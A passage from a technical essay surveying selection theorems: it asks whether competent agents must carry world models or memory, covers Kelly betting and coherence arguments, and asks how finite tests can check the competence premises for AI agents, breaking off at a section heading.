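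The evaluator can even average over the bets about a single transition. This gives a much looser bound than Lu and colleagues' certificate, but the evaluator doesn't need to know the true probability. The best possible chance of success is at most 1, so an agent's regret on a bet is never larger than its chance of failing. If an agent wins 95% of its bets about a transition, averaged over all values of $k$, its average regret on those bets is therefore at most 0.05.

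Assuming that the agent succeeds only on average affects how accurate the recovered model is, but not what kind of knowledge it contains. If taking an action counts as an intervention, the model describes the effects of interventions, as the causal models of Richens and Everitt do. Even if the agent is perfect, the model cannot generally be used to answer counterfactual questions. Suppose half of patients recover if they take a drug, and half recover if they don't. The transition probabilities are the same whether the drug does nothing or cures half of the patients and harms the other half.

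The table compares the guarantees. Its numerical column gives the largest error for $p = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and a depth of 201, which allows 100 trials. For Nayebi's theorem, the column instead gives the mean error with $g = 0.25$, including the terms of order $1/m$.

| Result | Required competence | Policy | Rate | Bound | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Regret at most $\delta$ on every goal up to the given depth | Deterministic | $1/\sqrt m$ | 0.053 | Imperfect agents may meet the premise only up to some depth |
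| Lu and colleagues | Regret at most $\delta$ on bets about one transition | Deterministic | $1/m + \delta$ | 0.037 | $\delta$ below 1/2; certification needs the true probability |
| Cifuentes, randomised policies | Regret at most $\delta$ on every goal up to the given depth | Any | $1/\sqrt m$ | 0.079 | $\delta$ below 1/2 |
| Cifuentes, two alternatives | Regret at most $\delta$ on every goal with two alternatives | Deterministic | $\log m/m$ | Over 0.3 | $\delta$ below 1/2; includes goals that almost never succeed |
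| Nayebi | Average regret at most $\delta$ on bets about all transitions | Any | $1/\sqrt m + \delta$ | 0.36 | No guarantee for any single transition; depends on the distribution |

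## What must an agent remember when it sees only part of the world?

The agents in the recovery theorems so far always saw the current state, so they only had to remember their progress toward their goal. Suppose an agent walks past a red or blue flag, then down a corridor to a door from which it can't see the flag. When pushed, the door opens with probability 3/4 if the flag was red and 1/4 if it was blue. The red-flag and blue-flag histories end in the same observation, but the agent should bet on the door opening only if the flag was red.

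Nayebi builds a theorem about memory from bets of this kind. A test is a finite sequence of actions together with a set of outcomes, such as "push, and the door opens". The agent bets on whether the outcome will be in the set, and the actions follow whichever way it bets. The idea comes from predictive state representations, which describe a system's state by the probabilities of what an agent could observe next, without mentioning hidden states. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) defines a test of length $k$ as a sequence of $k$ actions and the $k$ observations that follow them. A bet on such a test ends after $k$ steps, whereas the earlier bets needed unlimited time for returning to the same state.

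### The cost of merging two histories

The theorem concerns pairs of histories with the same last observation. It assumes that the policy works through a memory, so if two histories leave the memory in the same state, the agent bets the same way after both. We can call such a pair merged. A test separates a pair with margin $\gamma$ if its chance of success is at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$ after one history and at most $\tfrac12-\gamma$ after the other. Let $q$ be the chance that a randomly drawn pair is merged and that a randomly drawn test separates it. The agent's regret, averaged over both histories of each pair, is then at least

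$$\frac{q\,c(\gamma)}{2}, \qquad c(\gamma) = \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

To prove this, suppose the agent has merged the two flags and bets on the door opening with probability $b$. It is wrong with probability $1-b$ after a red flag and $b$ after a blue flag, so on average it is wrong half the time whatever $b$ is. By the betting lemma, regret is at least $c(\gamma)$ times the probability of the wrong bet, so it is at least $c(\gamma)/2$ for this pair and test. Such cases occur with probability $q$, and regret is never negative in the others.

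For the door, $\gamma = 0.25$ and $c(\gamma) = 2/3$. An agent that has forgotten the flag wins half its bets when it could win three quarters, so its regret is 1/3. If it meets a merged pair together with a separating test one time in ten, then $q = 0.1$ and its regret is at least 0.033. Conversely, an agent with a regret of 0.01 can have a $q$ of at most 0.03. The bound applies directly to imperfect agents in finite time, and deriving it doesn't require taking a limit.

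However, the regret in the theorem weights both histories of a pair equally, which an ordinary benchmark may not do. If 99% of flags are red, an agent that ignores them and always bets on the door opening has zero regret after red flags and 2/3 after blue ones. Its average regret on the benchmark is 0.0067, although its regret in the theorem's sense is still 1/3. To test whether the agent remembers the flag, an evaluator has to show it blue flags about as often as red ones.

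The conclusion also concerns only the information the agent retains. An agent that stores its complete transcript never merges two different histories into one memory state, so it satisfies the conclusion even if it makes little use of the transcript. The theorem is more informative when we apply it to a narrower internal state that the transcript must pass through to affect the bet.

By one of Nayebi's corollaries, if an agent's world switches between regimes that call for opposite bets, its memory must track the current regime. Nayebi compares the variables that do this to emotions. The comparison is looser than it sounds, because storing the colour of a flag that signals the regime would also satisfy the corollary.

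Another corollary does use a limit. If two memories both allow regret arbitrarily close to zero on the same tests, and neither keeps distinctions that are unnecessary for those tests, they are the same up to relabelling. With finitely many histories and tests, a small enough regret would suffice without the limit. Suppose every pair that needs separating comes up together with a separating test with probability at least $\mu$. An agent that merges even one such pair then has regret of at least $\mu\,c(\gamma)/2$, so an agent with less regret has merged none. But for $\mu$ of one in a million and $\gamma = 0.25$, this bound is about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, which is too small to measure in a few thousand runs.

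### How far ahead the tests look

Tests of length at most $\ell$ force an agent to keep only the distinctions that matter within $\ell$ steps. In the corridor just past the flag, the agent is ten moves from the door. Every test of up to ten steps has the same chance of success after a red flag as after a blue one, because the agent can see only the corridor and a closed door during that time. An agent that has already forgotten the flag can therefore have zero regret on all of these tests. The two histories differ only at step eleven, when the agent pushes the door, so with $\ell = 11$ the test "walk ten squares, push, and the door opens" separates them with a margin of 0.25.

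This limit is less severe if the evaluator also sets tests further down the corridor. Many agents compute each memory state from the previous one and the latest action and observation. Once such an agent has merged two histories, they stay merged as long as the later actions and observations are the same. So if it does well on one-step tests at the door, it must have remembered the colour all the way there. Short tests can therefore establish long memory if the episode is long enough to reach the point where the difference shows. This inference fails for an agent that can reread its whole record, since it may ignore the flag for ten steps and look it up at the door.

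In a world with finitely many hidden states, there is also a limit on how long the tests an agent needs can be. *Efficient Learning and Planning with Compressed Predictive States* (2013) explains that the probability of any test is a weighted sum of the probabilities of a limited set of core tests, which need not outnumber the hidden states. An agent can then treat two histories as the same if they give every core test the same probability. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this to connect representations based on core tests to other ways of simplifying a history.

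The core tests need at most $n-1$ steps to tell apart any two histories that give different probabilities for future outcomes, where $n$ is the number of hidden states. Each outcome sequence has a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. If tests one step longer add no list that is linearly independent of the earlier ones, even longer tests won't either. The empty test supplies the first independent list and there can be at most $n$, so at most $n-1$ increases in length can add another.

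Two hidden states may differ by too little to change a bet, though. Suppose a sound machine never jams and a worn one jams with probability 0.001 at each step, and the two are otherwise alike. A one-step test distinguishes them, since the chances of a jam are 0 and 0.001. But the right bet is "no jam" for both machines until the test is 693 steps long, when a worn machine is more likely than not to have jammed. On shorter tests, an agent that has forgotten which machine it is using bets just as well as one that remembers. The test must be 1,386 steps long before the worn machine's chance of jamming exceeds one half by a margin of 0.25.

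### From one side of a half to a probability

The machine shows a general weakness of simple bets. They reveal only whether a probability is above or below 1/2. Nayebi proves that even perfect answers to every such bet can fail to determine the probabilities. In a version of the example, a lamp will come on at the next step and stay on forever. It will be green with probability $r > 1/2$ and red otherwise, whatever the agent does. Every test then has a chance of 0, $1-r$, $r$ or 1, and the best bet is always the one that wins if the lamp is green. An optimal agent therefore gives the same answers whether $r$ is 0.51 or 0.99.

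The bets about fully visible worlds avoided this problem because they were about how often a transition worked over many repetitions. Repetition doesn't help with the lamp, because its colour is settled once and every further look gives the same result.

Nayebi varies the alternative. The agent chooses between winning if the test succeeds and entering a lottery with a known chance $\lambda$ of winning. The observer offers $K$ evenly spaced values of $\lambda$. The estimate $\hat p$ is the share of these lotteries to which the agent prefers the test or, if the agent randomises, its average probability of preferring the test. With $K = 10$, the lotteries have chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the test has a 0.72 chance of succeeding, an optimal agent prefers it to the seven lotteries up to 0.65, so the estimate is 0.7.

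If $\bar\delta$ is the agent's average regret over all histories, tests and lotteries, then the mean squared error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p)^2\big] \le 2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

The last term is the rounding error, which is at most $1/(2K)$ before squaring. With $K = 1$, the only lottery is a fair coin, as in the simple bet, and the bound for a perfect agent is 1/4. With $K = 10$ and an average regret of 0.01, the typical (root mean square) error is at most 0.15, and infinitely many lotteries would lower this bound only to 0.14.

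So a small regret still permits a rather large error, because an agent with a slightly wrong probability chooses badly only when the lottery falls between its estimate and the truth, and then it doesn't lose much. An estimate that is off by 0.1 lowers the chance of winning by about 0.005 on average. I don't think a cleverer observer could do much about this, since an agent doesn't need a more exact probability to bet nearly right.

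The recovered numbers apply only to particular histories and tests of at most $\ell$ steps. To predict further ahead, an observer needs the rule for updating the chances after each action and observation. Nayebi shows how to recover this rule when a known, finite set of core tests is enough and the update is linear. These conditions may hold for a narrow task that the evaluator can reset.

The theorem requires very low average regret. In an example with five core tests, two actions and five possible observations, the observer has five ideal histories, each of which makes one core test certain and the other four impossible. The theorem applies only if the average regret is below about 0.00045, and at that level its bound on the error in the rule is still too large to be useful. Recovery becomes exact only as regret goes to zero, so exact recovery again depends on a limit.

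### When moving at random is enough

Nayebi asks what the agent can predict about its observations. Cifuentes keeps to the earlier question about the transition probabilities between the hidden states, and proves that the bound for randomised policies holds unchanged when the agent sees only part of the world. For example, the agent might be on the row of five squares with a sensor that sometimes reports only that it has failed, while the goals still refer to the actual squares.

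This theorem covers even an agent for which every state looks the same. If its regret is below 1/2 on all goals up to the required depth, an observer can still recover the world's transition probabilities. The proof works because an agent that moves at random eventually completes any number of trials, even without a working sensor. Each trial succeeds with the same probability $p$ as before, so the best possible chances for the two sides of a bet are also unchanged, and the agent's first move has to reflect them.

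Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive and gives two reasons for it besides the lack of a penalty for delay. The goals hardly depend on the world apart from $p$, so the agent only has to calculate correctly which bet is more likely to win. The goals also refer to hidden states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If goals were about observations instead, an agent that always sees the same thing could be optimal and know nothing. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover in that case.

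A blind agent could not have learned $p$ from its own observations. The process that produced its policy must have had access to the hidden states, for instance through a trainer who could see them and based the agent's rewards on them. The theorem is therefore better evidence about what information was used to produce the policy than about what the agent can work out while it acts.

It also requires almost no memory. The random mover only has to remember whether it has made its opening move. Another of Cifuentes's examples shows how much this depends on unlimited time. Two states look alike, and to reach a third, the agent must take one action in the first state and a different action in the second. A rule that always responds to the same observation with the same action never gets there, while random movement gets there with probability 1. But with a limit of two steps, random movement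 succeeds only a quarter of the time, while an agent that remembers having made its first move can succeed every time.

### An agent that isn't told which world it is in

Yamin and colleagues study an agent that always sees the current state and knows its goal, but does not know which of several environments (domains) it is in. The domain stays fixed for the episode and determines what the agent's actions do. This agent has to act on what it remembers, whereas the agent in Nayebi's theorems places bets on prescribed actions.

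Their theorem needs a bottleneck, which is a state that every sufficiently good policy reaches by step $T$ with probability at least $\rho$, in each of two domains. At the bottleneck the good actions in one domain must be bad in the other, and any bad action must lower the value of what follows by at least $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$. Suppose the agent falls short of the best possible value by at most $\varepsilon$ for every goal and in every domain. If

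$$\varepsilon < \tfrac12\,\rho\,\gamma^T \varepsilon_{\text{gap}},$$

where $\gamma$ is now the discount factor, then the agent's memory at the bottleneck must have a different distribution in the two domains.

The reasoning is close to Nayebi's. A wrong action at the bottleneck reduces performance by at least $\rho\gamma^T\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ times its probability, so a good agent rarely takes one. It must therefore nearly always choose from one set of actions in the first domain and from the other set in the second. The state and the goal are the same in both domains, so only the memory can account for the difference. With $\rho = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $T = 10$ and a gap of 0.5, the agent may fall short by up to 0.23. If it falls short by 0.05, the two memory distributions differ by at least 0.78 in total variation, where 1 means no overlap.

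The result therefore requires neither exact optimality nor infinite time. The value is defined as an infinite discounted sum, but the proof depends only on the visit to the bottleneck and the loss that follows a bad choice there, and the same argument works for a fixed number of steps. The theorem assumes uniform competence, although its proof uses only one goal for each pair of domains.

The theorem doesn't require a long history either. Yamin and colleagues trained agents in ForkWorld, a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork with a goal at the end of each arm. The "up" and "down" actions work normally in one domain and are swapped in the other. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify the domain from each agent's internal state at the fork.

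| Agent | Success rate | Classifier accuracy on later visits to the fork |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Last three observations and the actions between them | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent memory of states | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent memory of states and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| No memory, but told the domain | 1.00 | not reported |

The agent with a window of three observations did at least as well as the recurrent agents, which can in principle remember information from the start of the episode. With eight training runs per agent, the differences among these three agents are within the noise. A recurrent agent that was told the domain also reached only 0.78, so the recurrent agents' failures probably come more from training than from forgetting. A short window is enough here because every vertical move reveals the domain again. In the corridor with the flag, the evidence appears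 only once, ten moves before the door, so it would no longer be in the window when the agent reached the door.

ForkWorld illustrates the idea behind the theorem better than it illustrates the theorem itself. On the first visit to the fork, the classifier was at chance for every agent because nothing in the corridor distinguishes the domains. The best an agent can do is guess and turn back if it moves the wrong way. By the paper's reward figures, this leaves it about 0.019 short of the best value on average, while the theorem's condition allows at most about 0.0095, so no agent that has to discover the domain can meet the premise in this world. The separation on later visits is real, but the theorem does not predict it, since an agent following a near-optimal policy has no reason to return to the fork. A flag in the corridor identifying the domain would have made the premise attainable.

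Yamin and colleagues also prove that memory can contain a model of the domain's dynamics. If the memory is enough to predict the values of a rich set of one-step goals to within a small error, it also determines each action's next-state distribution to within about twice that error. This is a weaker kind of selection theorem, because it assumes something about the memory rather than about performance, and the value of a one-step goal already gives information about the next state. In ForkWorld, a decoder reading the state-only recurrent memory mispredicted the next square at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common square. For the agent without memory, the decoder did no better than that guess.

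## Do theorems about betting and consistent preferences depend on the long run?

The theorems about world models and memory take the agent's goal as given. Wentworth also classes two older families of results about goals as selection theorems. The Kelly rule picks out agents that act as if they valued the logarithm of their wealth, and coherence theorems pick out agents whose choices fit some utility function and set of probabilities. The Kelly rule depends heavily on the long run, while coherence theorems need only a few trades but require that the agent never accept a sure loss, however small.

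### How long the long run is

Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet at even money on a coin that lands heads with probability $p$ above one half. Staking a fraction $f$ of current wealth multiplies that wealth by $1+f$ after a win and by $1-f$ after a loss, so the expected growth of log wealth per bet is

$$g(f) = p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f).$$

This is largest at $f = 2p-1$. For a coin that wins 60% of the time, the Kelly gambler therefore stakes 20% of their wealth on every toss.

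Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, compared the Kelly rule with every other strategy, including those that vary the stake. If a rival's expected log growth falls short of the Kelly gambler's by amounts that add up to infinity over successive bets, then with probability 1 the Kelly gambler's wealth eventually exceeds any multiple of the rival's.

Taking the limit turns a small average advantage into certainty, but it also makes any finite stretch of bad betting irrelevant. A gambler who stakes 10% on each of the first thousand bets and 20% on every bet after that gives up only a finite total, and so is not dominated in the theorem's sense. Yet someone who staked 20% from the start would typically be about 160 times richer.

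The Kelly gambler's lead in log wealth over a rival who always stakes 10% grows by an average of 0.0051 per bet, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Over $n$ bets, the average lead grows in proportion to $n$ and its standard deviation in proportion to $\sqrt n$. After 100 bets the average lead is 0.51 and the standard deviation is 1.0, so the Kelly gambler is ahead with a probability of about 69%. That probability reaches 95% after roughly 1,050 bets. The Kelly gambler leads only after winning more than 57.5% of the tosses, so the rival has a 64% chance of being ahead after two bets. Even after 100 bets, there is an 18% chance that the Kelly gambler has less money than someone who never bet.

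These figures assume that both gamblers bet on the same tosses. If they bet on separate coins, their luck no longer cancels, and reaching 95% takes about 5,100 bets. This case is more realistic for animals or firms, which rarely face identical luck.

If the rival's stake differs from Kelly's by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the rival loses about

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{8p(1-p)}$$

in log wealth per bet, and the Kelly gambler needs about $43\,p(1-p)/\varepsilon^2$ shared bets to lead with 95% probability. Against a stake of 19% this is about 104,000 bets. Selection by wealth over $n$ bets can therefore pin down the stake only to within a margin proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, which at 10,000 bets is still about three percentage points.

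The Kelly stake takes longer to pull ahead when the bettor's edge is smaller. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, considers a coin that wins 51% of the time, for which the Kelly stake is 2%. After 10,000 bets, the Kelly stake's lead over a 1% stake is only half a standard deviation, which again means a 69% chance of being ahead. Thorp concludes that there is no upper limit on how long the Kelly stake can take to dominate a given rival.

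Breiman also proved a bound on waiting times that is useful for any finite target. On average, no strategy reaches a target more than a fixed number of bets sooner than Kelly, and that number is the same for every strategy and target. With the 60% coin, it is at most about nine. Doubling the initial wealth takes the Kelly gambler between 34 and 44 bets on average, and no strategy can average fewer than 34.

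### Deadlines and prizes

A fixed deadline can favour quite different strategies. If the gambler wants to double their money within three bets, the Kelly rule cannot succeed, because three wins multiply wealth by only 1.73. The best strategy succeeds with probability 0.648. The gambler stakes half their wealth on the first toss. If they win, they stake just enough to reach the target, and do so again if that bet loses. If they lose the first toss, they stake everything on the second and, if they win, everything again on the third.

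Breiman found that for any target wealth and any number of bets, the same strategy gives the best chance of reaching the target for every probability of heads $p$ above one half. An observer who sees a gambler follow this strategy learns only that the coin favours heads, whereas an observer who sees a Kelly stake can calculate $p$ exactly. As the number of bets grows, the Kelly rule's chance of reaching the target approaches the best possible. At 100 bets, it has a 76% chance of at least doubling the initial wealth, compared with 98% for the best strategy.

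The Kelly rule does worse in short contests that reward only the richest. Suppose 1,000 gamblers stake everything on each of ten tosses and another 1,000 follow Kelly, with each gambler betting on a separate coin. About six of the reckless gamblers end with 1,024 times their initial wealth and the rest are broke, while no Kelly gambler has more than 6.2 times. A process that kept only the richest gambler would almost certainly keep a reckless one. The selection theorem for the Kelly rule applies to processes that compound wealth over many rounds, and the rule can fail badly in processes that pick winners after a few.

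### Samuelson's objection

Samuelson accepted the mathematics of the Kelly rule but not the advice drawn from it. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), he granted that in a long enough series the log maximiser will almost surely beat an investor with Samuelson's own tastes for risk. He argued that beating that investor is a different aim from satisfying those tastes. His earlier paper, *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971), showed that for utilities of the form $w^\gamma/\gamma$, with $\gamma$ not zero, the Kelly rule is suboptimal over any number of periods and never becomes a good approximation.

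The 60% coin gives a striking example with $\gamma = -1$, where the utility of wealth $w$ is $-1/w$ and poverty counts heavily. The best stake is then 10.1%, so the 10% gambler is almost optimal. At Kelly's 20%, the expected value of $1/w$ after one bet is

$$\frac{0.6}{1.2} + \frac{0.4}{0.8} = 1,$$

exactly what it was before. Someone with this utility is therefore indifferent between following the Kelly rule for a million bets and not betting at all. A hundred bets at 10%, by contrast, are worth as much to this person as a certain 2.8-fold increase in wealth. The Kelly gambler is very likely to be ahead after 10,000 bets, but the unlikely bad outcomes cancel all the benefit.

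Such outcomes can occur even in very favourable games. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, describes a simulation of 1,000 runs of 700 bets each, in which every bet had an expected profit of 14%. Kelly betting ended ahead in 870 runs and multiplied the initial wealth more than a hundredfold in 166, but in the worst run it turned 1,000 into 18. Betting half the Kelly stake ended ahead in 954 runs but multiplied the initial wealth more than a hundredfold in only one. Ziemba agrees that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct, but defends the Kelly rule as useful for people who understand its risks.

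The objection limits the competence premise of a selection theorem. If wealth alone determines which agents remain, a gambler's preferences about wealth don't affect the result. But the theorem applies to agents whose wealth grows fastest, and an agent that serves its own goals very well over a finite horizon may have no tendency to maximise log wealth.

### Optimal in a single bet

The log-wealth rule is also optimal in a contest that lasts only one bet. Bell and Cover (1980), in *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment*, considered two investors who each start with one unit of capital and want to end with at least as much money as the other. Both can invest in the same assets, whose joint probabilities they know. Before investing, each may exchange their unit for a random amount that is never negative and averages one unit. An optimal strategy is to exchange the unit for an amount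 drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, then invest it in the portfolio that maximises expected log wealth.

The proof depends on an inequality that Bell and Cover (1988), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, use for a much wider class of contests. If $S^*$ is wealth under the log-optimal portfolio and $S$ is wealth under any other, then

$$E\!\left(\frac{S}{S^*}\right) \le 1.$$

Let $Y$ be this ratio, including the rival's own gamble. Because that gamble is fair, the average of $Y$ is still at most 1. A uniform draw between 0 and 2 is at least as large as $Y$ with probability at least $1 - Y/2$. Averaged over $Y$, this probability is at least one half, so no opponent has a better than even chance of finishing strictly ahead.

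Without the gamble the claim is false. With the 60% coin, a rival who stakes 30% beats the Kelly gambler whenever the coin lands heads, 60% of the time. The gamble lowers the rival's chance of winning to exactly 50%, but a quarter of the time it leaves the gambler with less than half of their capital, and on average it loses as much log wealth as 15 Kelly bets gain. So winning this contest requires both the Kelly portfolio and a risk that a Kelly gambler would refuse.

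Other ways of scoring the contest require no gamble. If each gambler's payoff is their expected share of the pair's combined wealth, plain Kelly betting is optimal in a single round. Against the rival who stakes 30%, the Kelly gambler is behind most of the time but has an expected share of 50.1%. Scoring by expected share seems a better model of selection in a population than a contest for first place, since a lineage or firm with a slightly smaller share usually survives.

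Bell and Cover extend these results to any fixed number of rounds. The inequality also implies that, at any time chosen in advance, the chance that a rival has at least twice the Kelly gambler's wealth is at most one half, and the chance of at least ten times is at most one tenth. These guarantees hold after finitely many rounds, but they only protect against falling far behind, which is much weaker than eventual dominance.

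### Losing for certain in a few trades

Coherence theorems do not need a long series of bets. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a cent for each improvement. A trader can swap its apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple. After three trades the agent has its apple back and is three cents poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump.

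A Dutch book does the same with probabilities. Suppose an agent will pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow, and 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. A bettor who sells the agent both tickets collects 1.20 and pays out 1 whether or not it rains, so the agent is certain to lose 0.20. Prices are coherent if no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Bruno de Finetti's Dutch book theorem establishes that coherent prices obey the laws of probability. Skyrms's *Coherence* includes the restriction to finitely many bets in the definition itself.

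The competence premise is therefore finite in time but exact, because it allows no sure loss, however small, from any combination of bets that a bettor could put together. It does allow losses that are merely likely. An agent that prices rain in a desert at 0.99 and dry weather at 0.01 is coherent, but it will lose almost every time. Coherence requires the agent's probabilities to fit together but not to match the world, whereas a Kelly gambler with the wrong $p$ accumulates wealth more slowly or goes broke.

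*Selection Theorems* describes another limit on the conclusion, which is that an agent with internal state can avoid dominated strategies without having a single utility function. Its choices may be Pareto-optimal for several utility functions, meaning that no alternative would be better by one of them without being worse by another. The fruit trader's victim could protect itself more crudely by remembering that it had started with the apple and refusing to pay to get it back.

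### Measuring small inconsistencies

Almost no real agent has perfectly coherent prices. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, therefore ask how much a bettor can be certain to win from an incoherent agent, relative to the size of the bets. For the two weather tickets, the agent's sure loss is 0.20. Dividing by the tickets' total face value of 2 gives a rate of 0.1, while dividing by the face value of the larger ticket gives 0.2.

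The rate per unit of face value equals the distance from the agent's prices to the nearest coherent prices, measured by the largest change in any one price. Here the agent could become coherent by lowering both prices to 0.50, a change of 0.1 each, which equals the rate. The two are equal whenever there are finitely many bets and outcomes. The proof uses a game in which one player divides a unit of face value among bets against the agent, and the other chooses probabilities for the outcomes. The first player wins the agent's average loss on those bets under those probabilities. By the minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same whichever player moves first. If the bettor moves first, the value is the largest sure loss, and if the probabilities are chosen first, it is the distance to the nearest coherent prices.

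An approximate coherence theorem holds without taking a limit. If nobody can extract a sure loss of more than $\delta$ per unit of face value, then some coherent set of probabilities lies within $\delta$ of all the agent's prices, so the conclusion weakens only in proportion to $\delta$. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* likewise recommends pairing a measure of Dutch book loss with a corresponding measure of distance from coherence.

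Whether a violation counts as small still depends on how it is measured. Suppose an agent will pay 0.02 for a ticket on each of 100 equally fast horses. Each ticket pays 1 if its horse wins, so it is worth 0.01. A bettor who sells the agent all 100 tickets takes in 2 and pays out 1. The agent's loss is only 0.01 per unit of face value, but it is half of what the agent spent. Schervish and colleagues also define rates that divide the loss by the amount one side must set aside to cover its bets, and on the agent's side that rate is 0.5.

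They apply the same method to the common scientific habit of always testing at the 5% level, however noisy the instrument. In their example, a statistician wants to know whether a quantity is 0 or 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the 5% test is the best choice only for someone who gave the value 0 a prior probability of 0.76. If the standard deviation is 2, that prior must be 0.67. Anyone who trades on both tests is in effect quoting two prices for one event. The largest sure loss is small, at 8.3% of what the statistician would have to set aside, which may explain why the habit survives.

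### Fees and missing offers

Transaction costs remove small sure losses. If the bettor pays a fee of $c$ per unit of face value on each bet, a set of bets guarantees a profit only if the agent's rate of incoherence is above $c$. A fee of 0.10 per ticket protects the agent with the two weather prices, and a fee of only 0.01 protects the agent at the racecourse, although its prices are double what they should be. In a market with fees, the pressure toward coherence stops once prices are within $c$ of some set of probabilities.

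The pressure also depends on somebody making the right offers. If bettors offer only tickets on rain and never on dry weather, any price between 0 and 1 avoids a sure loss. The agent with the circular taste in fruit gives up a cent for nothing only if all three swaps are available, and a trader who doesn't know its preferences has to find them by trial and error. A benchmark of unrelated single choices might never expose the cycle, because each choice looks reasonable on its own. The limit here is the range of tasks, and giving the agent more time helps only if the missing offers then appear.

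Where the offers do exist, a money pump theorem can also allow some loss. Suppose no cycle of swaps extracts more than $\delta$ per swap on average. Pick a starting option, and let the value of any other option be the most that a chain of swaps leading to it could extract, after deducting $\delta$ for each swap. This maximum exists because no cycle extracts anything after the deduction. The agent then never pays more for a swap than the difference between the two values plus $\delta$, so within that margin it acts as if it had a utility function. If some cycle does extract more than $\delta$ per swap on average, a bettor can find one that does so and is no longer than the number of options.

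Thomas Kwa, who wrote up the prize theorem about agent-like structure, asked for approximate versions of the existing selection theorems and listed three candidates. One was a rate at which any gambler who deviates from Kelly by $\varepsilon$ falls behind. For even-money bets, the loss is about $\varepsilon^2/(8p(1-p))$ per bet, and the number of bets needed for a given confidence follows from it. Another was an approximate good regulator theorem. A graded version of this theorem exists, in which a nearly optimal regulator has to keep only a rounded version of the posterior.

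The remaining candidate concerns the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, under which an agent maximises expected utility if its preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms. Kwa suggested that an agent satisfying weakened axioms should be likely under Boltzmann rationality, a model in which the odds of choosing one option over another grow exponentially with the difference in utility. Neither the measures of incoherence nor the tolerant money pump theorem establishes this. The measures deal with prices for bets when the value of money is already fixed, and the theorem covers only outcomes that are certain. Assuming a small average loss would not be enough either. An agent that makes a choice ten units of utility worse than the alternative once in 1,000 times loses only 0.01 units on average, but the Boltzmann model with a scale of one unit gives such a choice odds of about 1 in 22,000.

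## Do present AI agents meet these premises, and can a finite test show it?

Anyone who wants to apply one of these theorems to a real agent has to check its premise, and every check is finite. Suppose an agent faces $N$ tasks drawn at random and completes them all. If its chance of failing a random task were $q$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-q)^N$, which is below 5% whenever

$$q > 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

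After 300 tasks without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the agent fails less than 1% of such tasks. (One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.) An agent's regret on a task never exceeds its chance of failing, so the 1% limit also applies to its average regret.

This is evidence only of average competence. An agent that always fails on one task in 1,000 has a worst-case regret of 1, but it has a 74% chance of completing 300 random tasks without a failure.

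The limit also applies only to the mix of tasks in the test. If no task is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the limit, or 10% after 300 clean tests. The test sets no limit on the failure rate for kinds of task it could never have included.

Running the same tasks again does not replace testing new ones. An evaluator who runs 50 tasks six times each has 300 runs but has sampled only 50 of the possible tasks. Even if the agent passes every run, it might always fail on up to 5.8% of possible tasks.

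Time causes a similar problem. If an agent completes 300 episodes of 1,000 steps without an accident, and the risk is the same at every step, that risk is below about 1 in 100,000. In a single run of 100,000 steps, the chance of an accident could still be 63%. If the risk grows with time, for instance because the agent's memory fills up after 1,000 steps, the short episodes can't measure that increase. So testing a premise that requires success forever always takes some assumption about how the agent behaves beyond the test.

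### A hundred thousand goals

An evaluator can establish uniform competence by testing alone only by testing every goal in the family. The recovery theorem requires only specific bets, but Letcher and colleagues count 100,000 of them at a depth of 50, or 50 for each transition, even for a small world with 20 states and 5 actions.

If the agent fails on just one of these goals, an evaluator who picks goals at random needs to test 95,000 different ones for a 95% chance of finding the failure. If success depends partly on chance, testing each goal once is not enough. Suppose the best possible agent could achieve every goal with certainty, and the evaluator wants to show that the tested agent fails none of them more than 10% of the time. For 95% confidence about all the goals at once, the tested agent would need 138 runs without a failure on each goal, or 13.8 million runs in total.

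Even an optimal agent loses many of the bets in the proof. In the earlier example with ten trials and a transition probability of 0.8, it loses 38% of the time when it bets on at most eight successes. A lost bet therefore doesn't prove regret. To calculate the regret, the evaluator must know the best possible chance of success, which depends on the transition probability that the procedure is supposed to find.

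An evaluator can avoid this circularity by watching the agent carry out the trials and counting how often the transition works. A depth of 50 allows 24 trials per bet and therefore 25 different bets on each transition, half as many as in the rough count above. If the agent completes all 25 bets, the evaluator sees 600 attempts at the transition, and the standard error of the estimate is at most 0.02. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$, the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 0.11.

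So checking the premise in this way gives the evaluator a better model of the world than the one the theorem extracts from the agent. As with Lu and colleagues' certificates, the evaluator then learns mainly about the agent from the bets. Richens and colleagues expect many other small sets of tasks to be enough to recover a model, so an evaluator might find a set that is easier to run, though the agent would still have to be competent on it.

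### Twenty-seven hours at even odds

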